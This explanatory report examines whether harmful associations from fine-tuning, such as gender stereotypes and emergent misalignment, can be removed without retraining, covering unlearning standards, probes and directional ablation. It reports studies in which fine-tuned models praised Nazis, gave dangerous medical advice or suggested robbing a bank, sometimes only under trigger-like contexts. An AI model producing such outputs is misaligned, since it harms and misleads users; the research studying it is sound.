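# Can harmful associations learned in fine-tuning be removed without retraining?

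## What would it mean to remove a harmful association from a fine-tuned model?

Large language models learn associations from their training examples, such as between a profession and a gender, or between a kind of question and a kind of answer. Some of these associations are harmful. Developers usually adapt a model to a new purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and this can introduce harmful associations or strengthen existing ones. Whether such an association can be removed without retraining depends a good deal on what counts as removal, and researchers have used the word for several different results.

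Two cases show how much such associations can differ. The first is a gender stereotype. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) had three openly available chat models continue sentences that leave a person's gender open, such as "My friend is a nurse". The models mostly made nurses women and electricians men. They had this stereotype before the researchers began training them, and probably learned it from the ordinary text used in their initial training.

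The other association came from fine-tuning itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a chat model made by OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

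Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced the broad effect on the team's test questions. The team therefore suspected that the models generalise from the apparent ill will behind giving users insecure code that they didn't request, more than from the flawed code itself.

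Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and also got it by fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from the car-maintenance model. When a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o lists freelance work first, while the fine-tuned model's first idea is to rob a bank.

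### Where an association sits in a model

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, using far less data, for a purpose such as polite conversation or legal drafting. Most public chat models have already been fine-tuned, so this report uses "base model" to mean the model as it was before the fine-tuning in question. In the insecure-code case, the base model is GPT-4o, although it was already a finished assistant.

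Fine-tuning can change the existing weights, or it can leave them alone and add new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds new ones. A model's weights come in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices B and A and has the model compute with

W + (α/r) · BA

where the rank r sets how thin B and A are and α scales their effect. Bouchouchi and colleagues used r = 128 and α = 256 when they fine-tuned their models to reduce gender bias. On a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds some 16.8 million weights, an adapter of that rank adds about one million. Because W itself never changes, the developer can detach the adapter and have the base model back exactly. After ordinary fine-tuning, that takes a saved copy.

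The model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises that list at each of its layers, typically dozens. The last token's hidden state draws on everything before it, and the model uses the final version to compute the probability of each possible next token. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and many concepts seem to vary along a line in that space, which researchers call a direction. Bouchouchi and colleagues computed a direction for gender by averaging the differences between the representations of paired words such as "woman" and "man", or "she" and "he". The dot product of that direction with the hidden state for "My friend is a nurse" measures how strongly the model links the sentence to women.

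### Expressed, encoded and used

A model expresses an association when the association appears in its outputs. It encodes the association when someone can detect it in the hidden states, whether or not it appears in the outputs. Researchers usually detect it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. But a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the association, that is, whether removing it would change the outputs.

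A model can make little use of a property even when that property is easy to read from its hidden states. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. A probe on BERT's hidden states was 85 per cent accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased this property by removing, one after another, the directions that a linear classifier could use to detect it. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent when the target words were visible to it, and fell by less than a percentage point when they were hidden, as they are in its training. Parts of speech (such as noun and verb) were about as easy to read, but erasing them reduced accuracy on visible words from 94 to 12 per cent,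 while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56. So BERT relied on parts of speech at that point in its computation and made almost no use of phrase boundaries.

Bouchouchi and colleagues ran a similar test on gender. Removing the gender direction from the hidden states eliminated most of the stereotyping in the completions, so the model was using that association. But whether a model uses an association depends on the prompt. One that has no effect on a recipe may affect the pronouns in a bedtime story, so a finding of "encoded but unused" holds only for the tasks tested.

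### When is an encoded association harmful?

About 90 per cent of registered nurses in the United States were women in 2014. A model that could not represent this fact would be worse at answering questions about the profession, and no fairer. The problem arises when the model uses the statistic to assume that a particular nurse is a woman, though the prompt doesn't give the nurse's gender. American employment law makes a similar distinction. An employer filling a job that requires height may not reject a tall woman because women are shorter on average.

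Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, sort bias tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests are about the world as it is, normative tests are about how a model should treat people, and correlation tests, such as having a model complete "The woman worked as", don't specify which of the two the answer should reflect. More than half of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed were correlation tests, and 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. A model that always did so would fail at other tasks. For example, they point out that associating women with shopping may look harmful, but a model needs that association to recognise the stereotype.

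The nurse test also measures a correlation, and its scoring rule is a choice. Bouchouchi and colleagues subtract the number of male continuations from the number of female ones and divide by the total, including neutral continuations. A model that made nine in ten nurses women, in line with the American workforce, would score 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 and so count as strongly biased. That may well be the right judgment for sentences about an unknown friend, but it concerns how a model should write, not whether the statistic is true.

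A workable rule is that an encoded association is harmful when the model uses it, or readily could, to assume something about a person that the prompt leaves open, or to decide how to treat them. A similar rule applies to malice. A model must represent wicked characters to write a thriller or recognise a threat. OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. This direction does harm only when it shapes the answers the assistant gives in its own voice.

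### Four standards of removal

A developer who claims to have removed an association could mean any of four things, listed below in what seems to be order from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | Nurse and electrician | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Clean outputs: ordinary tests find nothing | "My friend is a nurse" leads to no marked preference for "she" | Everyday questions get harmless answers |
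| Robust outputs: unusual prompts and more training do not bring the behaviour back | The preference stays away in stories and role-play as well | Questions laid out like coding tasks get harmless answers too |
| Erasure: nobody can read the concept from the hidden states | A probe cannot tell "nurse" from "electrician" by gender | A probe finds no trace of malicious intent |
| Equivalence: the model matches one that never trained on the harmful data | The model matches one whose training text lacked the stereotype | The model matches one that never saw the insecure code |

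Equivalence has a formal definition, which comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to undo the effect of chosen training data. Write D for the training data, F for the part to forget, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, define exact unlearning by the condition

Pr(A(D without F)) = Pr(U(D, F, A(D)))

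Probabilities come in because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data give different weights, so the definition compares the whole spread of models that each route could produce. Approximate unlearning asks for less: for any set τ of possible models,

Pr(U(D, F, A(D)) ∈ τ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D without F) ∈ τ) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that fix how much difference to tolerate. Shankar and colleagues regard true forgetting in large models as an open problem, and much of the field no longer aims at it. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, separates methods that try to remove knowledge from the weights from methods that only try to keep it out of the output, which may work on the prompt, the hidden states or the output scores.

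Harmless answers to ordinary prompts are weak evidence of how a model will respond to unusual ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions or to a user who mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They call this conditional misalignment, harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a good reason. GPT-4.1 appeared aligned on the plain test questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions were presented as part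 of preparing a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, so the size of the gap varies from model to model.

Further training can also bring back an association that no longer shows in a model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had completely unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A freshly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage came from what its original weights still held. Since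 any model will learn Korean from enough Korean text, a fair robustness standard is that a removed association should return no faster than a model without it would learn it.

A model with robust outputs may still fail the test of erasure because it encodes the information, and this need not be a fault. Phrase boundaries could be decoded from BERT but barely affected its predictions. A model could likewise encode the make-up of the nursing profession and never, under any prompt, guess the sex of a particular nurse. Requiring erasure in such a case would mean removing accurate knowledge, and the edit can weaken other knowledge too. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) distinguishes words like "salesperson", which only a stereotype ties to a gender, from words like "king", which are gendered by definition. It estimates how strongly each kind of association affects the choice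 between "he" and "she" in Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had learned both in pretraining. An edit meant to erase the stereotype cut its influence from 0.234 to 0.118, but also cut the influence of factual gender almost in proportion, from 0.311 to 0.171.

Erasing a property from a model does not make it equivalent to a model that never learned the harmful association. The method that Elazar and colleagues used stops when no linear classifier can detect the property, so a nonlinear trace could remain. More fundamentally, a model trained only on text free of stereotypes would still encode gender, because that text would mention kings and mothers. Removing gender entirely from a model therefore makes it less like the stereotype-free model than it was before.

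A model can meet the equivalence standard, the most demanding in the table, and still fail the easiest, because equivalence concerns which data shaped the model rather than what it will produce. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so that pretraining could have taught a model nothing about them. Its yardstick for forgetting some of the authors is a "retain model" fine-tuned only on the others. Yet according to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a considerable portion of a retain model's answers about the missing authors contain the supposedly forgotten facts, perhaps because the two groups of authors are so alike. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that a developer could delete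 every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him.

### Three things called retraining

"Retraining" can mean any of three operations, which take very different amounts of effort. One is to train the fine-tuned model further on good examples. OpenAI used this method to repair emergent misalignment, describing it as training the model "again" on correct information, and the repair worked on the company's tests.

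In a restart, the developer discards the fine-tuned model and fine-tunes the base model again without the harmful examples. The retain model in *TOFU* shows what a restart would yield. If the original fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter, the developer can discard the adapter quickly, but still has to find the harmful examples and pay for another run.

Training a new base model on a cleaned body of text is the most drastic option. Bogen and colleagues mean this by "retraining from scratch", the so-called gold standard of unlearning, and note that it is often too expensive for today's very large models. Maini and colleagues also use the term "gold standard", but for their retain models, each of which takes one round of fine-tuning.

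For a developer with a faulty fine-tuned model, removing an association "without retraining" means removing it without restarting training or using a new base model. The developer may still train the faulty model further, edit its weights, or change its hidden states while it runs.

Whether restarting from an earlier model can remove an association depends on when the association was learned. GPT-4o did not give malicious advice before it was trained on insecure code, so going back to that version and leaving the code out necessarily produces a model equivalent to one never trained on it. Going back does not remove the stereotype in the nurse and electrician example, because the base model already has it. Only a new base model could be equivalent to one that never encountered the stereotype in training, and it is hard to say what its training data would be, since the stereotype appears in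 so much ordinary writing.

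## Does fine-tuning create harmful associations or strengthen ones the base model already had?

Restarting from the base model removes only what fine-tuning added, so a developer considering discarding a fine-tuned model needs to know where its harmful association came from. The source is clear in the insecure-code and nurse examples. In many other cases it is harder to identify, because a base model can contain the components of an association without showing it. Fine-tuning may then need to change the model only slightly to bring the association out, and fine-tuning the base model again on different data may have the same effect.

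### What harmful fine-tuning builds on

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why it usually becomes malicious on other subjects too. They fine-tuned open models on subtly wrong answers about topics such as medicine and extreme sports, and every model they tested became broadly misaligned. In slides on the work, Soligo and colleagues report that mixing in good advice on other subjects did not keep the harm narrow. A penalty on changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere did. In its general form, a loss with such a penalty is

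L = L(harmful data) + λ · KL(fine-tuned model, base model)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the bad medical answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's, here on prompts about other subjects. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and λ sets its weight. Training with this penalty produced models that had learned the narrow task, so a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

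The team then compared the narrow and general solutions. The general one was more efficient, reducing the training loss further for a weight change of the same overall size. It was also more stable, since random disturbances to it raised the training loss less. Finally, it changed the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than a narrow weight change of the same size did.

The general solution's efficiency and stability help explain why training produces general malice, but only its effect on predictions of pretraining text is directly relevant to what the base model already had. That effect suggests that the general solution uses a concept the model was already using to predict text, perhaps because pretraining text contains many villains and bad advisers. OpenAI's finding of a direction for morally questionable characters in GPT-4o also suggests this. But Soligo and colleagues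 say that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding, and that they ran no pretraining experiments to check their hypotheses.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model and artificial data. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item of a sequence. The researchers arbitrarily labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, and varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining. They then trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, before fine-tuning it to give misaligned ones for one task in one domain. On the hardest task, raising the misaligned share of the pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the spread of misaligned answers to other domains, from about 7 to 15 per cent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between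 15 and 18 per cent. So pretraining can affect how far harmful fine-tuning spreads even after intervening alignment training, though not for every task, and nothing in this artificial data was harmful in itself.

In full-sized models, the base model's hidden states partly predict which prompts will get harmful answers after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran base models on the prompts from a harmful dataset and averaged the hidden states to find the dataset's centre. They measured how far 822 ordinary user prompts were from that centre, fine-tuned the models on the dataset, and had another model score the malice of the answers. Prompts closer to the centre got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and malice of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the base models'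 own answers, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Even so, fine-tuning introduced the malice, and how far it spread depended on how the base model already represented the prompts.

Li and colleagues doubt that a single general concept of misalignment explains these results. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and on financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. If they are right, fine-tuning on different harmful datasets draws on different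 things in the base model, and we learn little about the others by finding one.

Fine-tuning might also bring back harmful behaviour from pretraining. Most chat models have been through safety tuning, which is training meant to make their outputs harmless, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset might weaken the effect of that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give some support to this idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more.

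Fine-tuning appears to do more than wear away safety training, which would leave a misaligned model behaving much like the original pretrained model, from before any safety tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared seven misaligned models with their pretrained versions on 320 questions chosen to test for harm, and all seven differed significantly in how harmless their answers were. The scores tended to rise and fall on the same questions, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.30. That accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation, so the pretrained model had some influence but most of the pattern came from elsewhere. The researchers also note that different harmful datasets gave different patterns in the same starting model.

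After emergent misalignment, a developer can start again from the original model, whose safety tuning is undamaged. But that model still has whatever made it so easy to corrupt, so the misalignment could well return if the developer misses some of the harmful examples in the training data.

### A partisan direction before and after tuning

In one example, tuning hid a political slant that the base model had. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained with the Instruct version, which had also been trained to follow instructions and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

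In earlier work, Tam had trained a probe on the Instruct model's hidden states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, when given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican tweet higher about 93 per cent of the time. The probe's weights define a partisan direction, which gives each hidden state a score, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. Tam then gave both models the openings of 84 sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be".

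| | Pretrained model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The models' writing changed along with the scores. When asked to continue a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the pretrained model wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model described it from outside and listed its positions. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many features, of which few are active at once. Five of the features responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were occasionally active in the pretrained model but inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts.

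To test what the features did, Tam added some of them to the hidden states as each model generated text. With the anti-Biden feature added, the pretrained model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

That conclusion is a little too strong on both counts. The probe came from the Instruct model, and Tam acknowledges that the pretrained model would need its own probe before its scores could be read as partisan. The text the pretrained model wrote, with and without the added features, is better evidence that pretraining supplied the slant. The partisan direction is also still linked to the Instruct model's output, because amplifying the whole direction in Tam's earlier experiments sometimes reversed the model's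 stance. RLHF seems to have weakened that link enough that ordinary prompts don't bring out the slant. The slant is stronger in the pretrained model, so going back to that model would not remove it.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen associations the base model already had. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) made the same layer-by-layer measurement on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. It reports that in both versions the signal for occupations stereotyped as female peaked around layer 16 and then faded towards the output, while the signal for male-stereotyped occupations persisted or grew. The fading was milder in the pretrained version, so tuning appears to have increased an asymmetry that pretraining had already produced.

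### Asymmetries that tuning may have created

In 2024 two researchers found gender biases in OpenAI's models that looked unlike the familiar ones. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, showed the models sentences in the style of a schoolchild, misspellings included, and asked for a likely writer's name, age and gender. The sentences came in pairs, one with a stereotypically feminine detail and one with a masculine detail, such as a favourite colour of pink or blue. The researchers coded each answer as 1 for a girl, 0 for a boy and 0.5 for a non-binary writer, and calculated

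I = mean |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

An index of 0 means the model always followed the stereotype, and 1 means it always went against it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 on feminine sentences and 0.535 on masculine ones. It nearly always assigned feminine sentences to girls, but it also assigned masculine sentences to girls about half the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a milder version of the same imbalance, scoring 0.312 and 0.250 on masculine sentences.

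The moral dilemmas gave starker results. GPT-4 rated how acceptable various acts were for preventing a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Harassing a woman scored 1 every time, while harassing a man averaged 3.34. In a longer story about a bomb disposal expert, violence by a woman against a man averaged 6.40, while violence by a man against a woman averaged 1.75. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank such acts by how wrong they were, it did not distinguish by gender.

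Fulgu and Capraro attribute these asymmetries to fine-tuning for inclusivity, which they suspect focused more on women in traditionally male roles than on men in traditionally female ones, and more on violence against women than on violence against men. They have some indirect evidence. The gender gap was large for abuse and harassment, which are central to debates about gender equality, but not statistically significant for torture, which is less central. When they asked GPT-3.5 to explain an odd answer, its explanation sometimes included "diversity".

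This evidence cannot establish the cause, because the tests covered only finished chat models, with no version from before the tuning for comparison. A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what produced it. Pretraining could also account for some of the results. Plenty of girls like blue and play football, so a masculine detail may be a weaker sign of a child's gender than a feminine one, and the abuse of women appears in ordinary text far more often than the abuse of men.

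Later studies have compared base and tuned versions of other models, with mixed results. *Harsher on Male?* (2026), the closest of these to the moral dilemmas, tests how models respond to the same conflict when the person at fault is a man or a woman. Instruction-tuned models often took a more punitive tone towards men than their base versions did, while keeping a therapeutic tone towards women. This supports the idea that tuning contributes to such asymmetries by amplifying those already in the base model.

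*SPAGBias* (2026), which tests which gender models associate with various places, offers a more likely example of fine-tuning creating an association. The pretrained Llama 3 8B strongly associated every kind of space with men, while the instruction-tuned version associated some of them with women, a reversal that can't be explained as the original association getting stronger. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found both effects when it compared the answers that models gave to, or on behalf of, different groups. Tuning raised the level of expertise overall and left the ranking of the groups mostly unchanged, but it also introduced a systematic gap in reading level.

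For a developer who builds on a finished chat model, the base model includes both stereotypes from pretraining and any asymmetries the model's maker introduced in tuning. Restarting from the chat model will not remove either. Removing the maker's asymmetries would require returning to the pretrained model and redoing the maker's tuning differently.

### Does bias pass from pretraining to later tasks?

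Researchers were debating this before chat models became common. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the bias in the base model by adding random noise, subtracting a bias direction to varying degrees, or skipping pretraining.

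Reducing bias in the base model before fine-tuning hardly changed the final models. However much bias the researchers removed, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The fine-tuning data accounted for far more of the classifier's bias. A 10 per cent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the classifier's accuracy on women relative to men. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the researchers had for nurses was associated with a 0.5 per cent change in the same measure.

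Restarting with better data may not help. Steed and colleagues evened out the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation and fine-tuned again, and the disparities stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). Their explanation is that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences in which people use them. A restart can remove a harmful pattern from fine-tuning only if the new data lacks that pattern.

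*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reached a more hopeful result. It fine-tuned a model with an objective that reduced bias, then fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective, and some of the reduction in bias lasted. The two findings are compatible because the methods of repair differed, but they show that "bias transfers" is too vague a claim unless it specifies which bias and which fine-tuning.

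*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies often failed to find transfer because they tested bias differently before and after fine-tuning. The paper uses the same test for both. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. The bias for an occupation is the difference between how often the model picks it for "he" and for "she". The same occupations leaned the same way in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B (correlation 0.99) and Falcon 40B (0.98). The average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent in Falcon, though Falcon's bias rose slightly on sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person.

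Such close agreement makes it likely that these stereotypes date from pretraining, although Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. The data for both stages comes from the same culture, so similar stereotypes in each dataset could also explain the agreement. One way to separate the effects of the two stages is to vary the pretrained model and keep the fine-tuning the same. *From Global to Local* (2025) did this with versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. It compared bias before and after fine-tuning in 28 combinations of test and social group and found no consistently strong relationship.

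Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, and repeated this with three random seeds. They then scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. Stereotyping is on the list, but most of the biases are not social stereotypes. The models grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. On a standard measure of separation between groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so a lot of variation remained unexplained, but the same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other people.

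Some of these biases were not detectable before fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues started again from the pretrained models and exchanged the datasets, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models positive. The direction of the bias was therefore largely set in pretraining, and fine-tuning brought it out, although comparing only the scores before and after fine-tuning would suggest that fine-tuning had created it.

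### Comparing the two models in practice

The basic check is to run the same measurement on the base model and the fine-tuned one. If the base model already has the association at full strength, a restart won't help. If the association is weaker in the base model, a restart should remove at most the difference. The comparison has to cover results on each kind of sentence as well as the average, because Falcon's average bias barely changed while its results on two kinds of sentence moved in opposite directions.

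A base model that is only pretrained continues text and may not answer questions. If the researcher gives it a plain sentence to complete and gives the tuned model a chat message, any difference could come from the format. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) therefore compares three conditions, which are the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on a plain prompt, the tuned version on the same plain prompt, and the tuned version in its usual chat format. The difference between the first two comes from the weights, and the difference between the last two from the format. The researchers also checked how many answers were usable, since tuned models can handle plain prompts badly. A tuned version of Mistral gave usable answers only 78 per cent of the time. A developer whose base model is already a chat model can skip the third condition and use identical prompts for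 both models.

Chance also affects how biased a fine-tuned model is. Itzhak and colleagues found that when models were fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. One fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that a dataset causes an association, particularly if the association is small.

A base model that scores near zero is the hardest case to interpret because the score fits two different situations. For GPT-4o before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, leaving out that code is enough to avoid the association. For OLMo before instruction tuning, most other datasets might have brought out the same bias. Measuring the base model more closely may not distinguish the two, but the developer can do so with a trial restart, which means fine-tuning the base model on a small, clean dataset with a few different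 seeds, for instance using LoRA adapters, and checking whether the association comes back.

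## How is a known stereotype measured in a model's hidden states?

Tests on a model's outputs miss any association that the model encodes but doesn't express on the prompts tested. Researchers with access to the weights can look for it in the hidden states. This is easiest when they know the stereotype in advance, because they can then write texts that differ only in the relevant attribute and compare the hidden states.

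### Scoring sentences along a gender direction

A gender direction comes from the average difference between paired words such as "she" and "he". If fᵢ and mᵢ are the hidden states, at one layer, of the female and male members of pair i, and there are k pairs, then

d = (1/k) · Σ (fᵢ − mᵢ)

v = d / ‖d‖

The second line scales the average to length 1, which gives the gender direction v. A sentence with hidden state h then has the score

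s = h · v

If zero lies midway between the average female and male scores, a positive score puts the sentence on the female side.

A single direction may not capture every difference between paired sentences. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) therefore applies principal component analysis to BERT's hidden states for the pairs, to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the differences. The method can also weight each direction by its share of that variation.

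The arithmetic is the same whether a hidden state has thousands of numbers or two. Suppose that "woman" minus "man" is (5, 3) and "she" minus "he" is (3, 3). Their average is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

| Text | Hidden state | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| woman | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| she | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| he | (−2, −1) | −2.2 |
| man | (−2, −2) | −2.8 |
| My friend is a nurse | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
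| My friend is an electrician | (−1, −2) | −2.0 |

Neither of the last two sentences gives the friend's gender, yet their scores are 3 apart. That gap means little on its own, since any two sentences will differ somewhat along almost any direction. The nurse sentence scores 2.0 and the electrician sentence 1.0 along (0.6, −0.8), a direction at right angles to v, so the gap there is only 1. In a real model, researchers can score the same neutral sentences along a thousand random directions and check whether the scores spread out more along v than along nearly all of those.

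Besides passing this check, the scores should place nurses and electricians on the sides that the stereotype predicts. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports that the dominant directions in real models are not the ones that carry demographic information. If v lies close to a dominant direction, the scores will spread widely for reasons unrelated to gender. A stricter comparison would use directions built from pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as singular and plural.

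### Removing the direction to see whether the model uses it

A large gap in scores shows that the model encodes the association but not that it uses it, as with phrase boundaries in BERT. Directional ablation tests for use by removing from each hidden state its component along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h · v is the score, and (h · v)v is the part of the hidden state that lies along the gender direction. Subtracting that part gives every sentence a score of zero, because v · v = 1, and leaves the rest of the hidden state, which is at right angles to v, unchanged.

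In the example, ablation changes the nurse sentence to (2, −1) − 1.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6) and the electrician sentence to (−1, −2) + 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8). Suppose the rest of the model computes the log-odds of "she" over "he" as h · (1, 0.5). Before the ablation, the log-odds are 1.5 for the nurse and −2.0 for the electrician, so the probabilities of "she" are 82 and 12 per cent. Afterwards, the log-odds are 0.4 and 0.2, and the probabilities are 60 and 55 per cent. The probabilities change because this model uses the gender direction to choose the pronoun. If it instead computed the log-odds as h · (0.6, −0.8), they would be 2.0 and 1.0 both before and after the ablation. The gender scores could still be read from the original hidden states, but they would not affect the choice of pronoun.

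A model can still encode the stereotype when the score is zero. The two sentences still have different hidden states after the ablation, and a new classifier could use the remaining differences to tell them apart. If those differences also vary with gender, the model still encodes the stereotype in a form that v doesn't capture.

In real models, later layers can recompute the attribute from the context, so researchers often ablate the direction at every layer. Removing anything from a hidden state may also disturb the output, so they need to ablate random directions for comparison. Bouchouchi and colleagues ran a test of this kind to show that their models used the gender direction, but an edit can pass the test and still repair the model poorly.

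### Probes and their controls

The direction v depends only on the average difference between pairs. A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples, and can take account of other ways in which the hidden states vary. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates

P(female | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels, and researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples left out of training. In Hai and Li's model, the best w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Hai and Li simulated cases where the gender signal overlapped with an unrelated difference in meaning. Trained probes stayed very close to the theoretical optimum,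 while scores along the plain gender axis got worse much faster, so those scores are more likely to mix up gender with topic.

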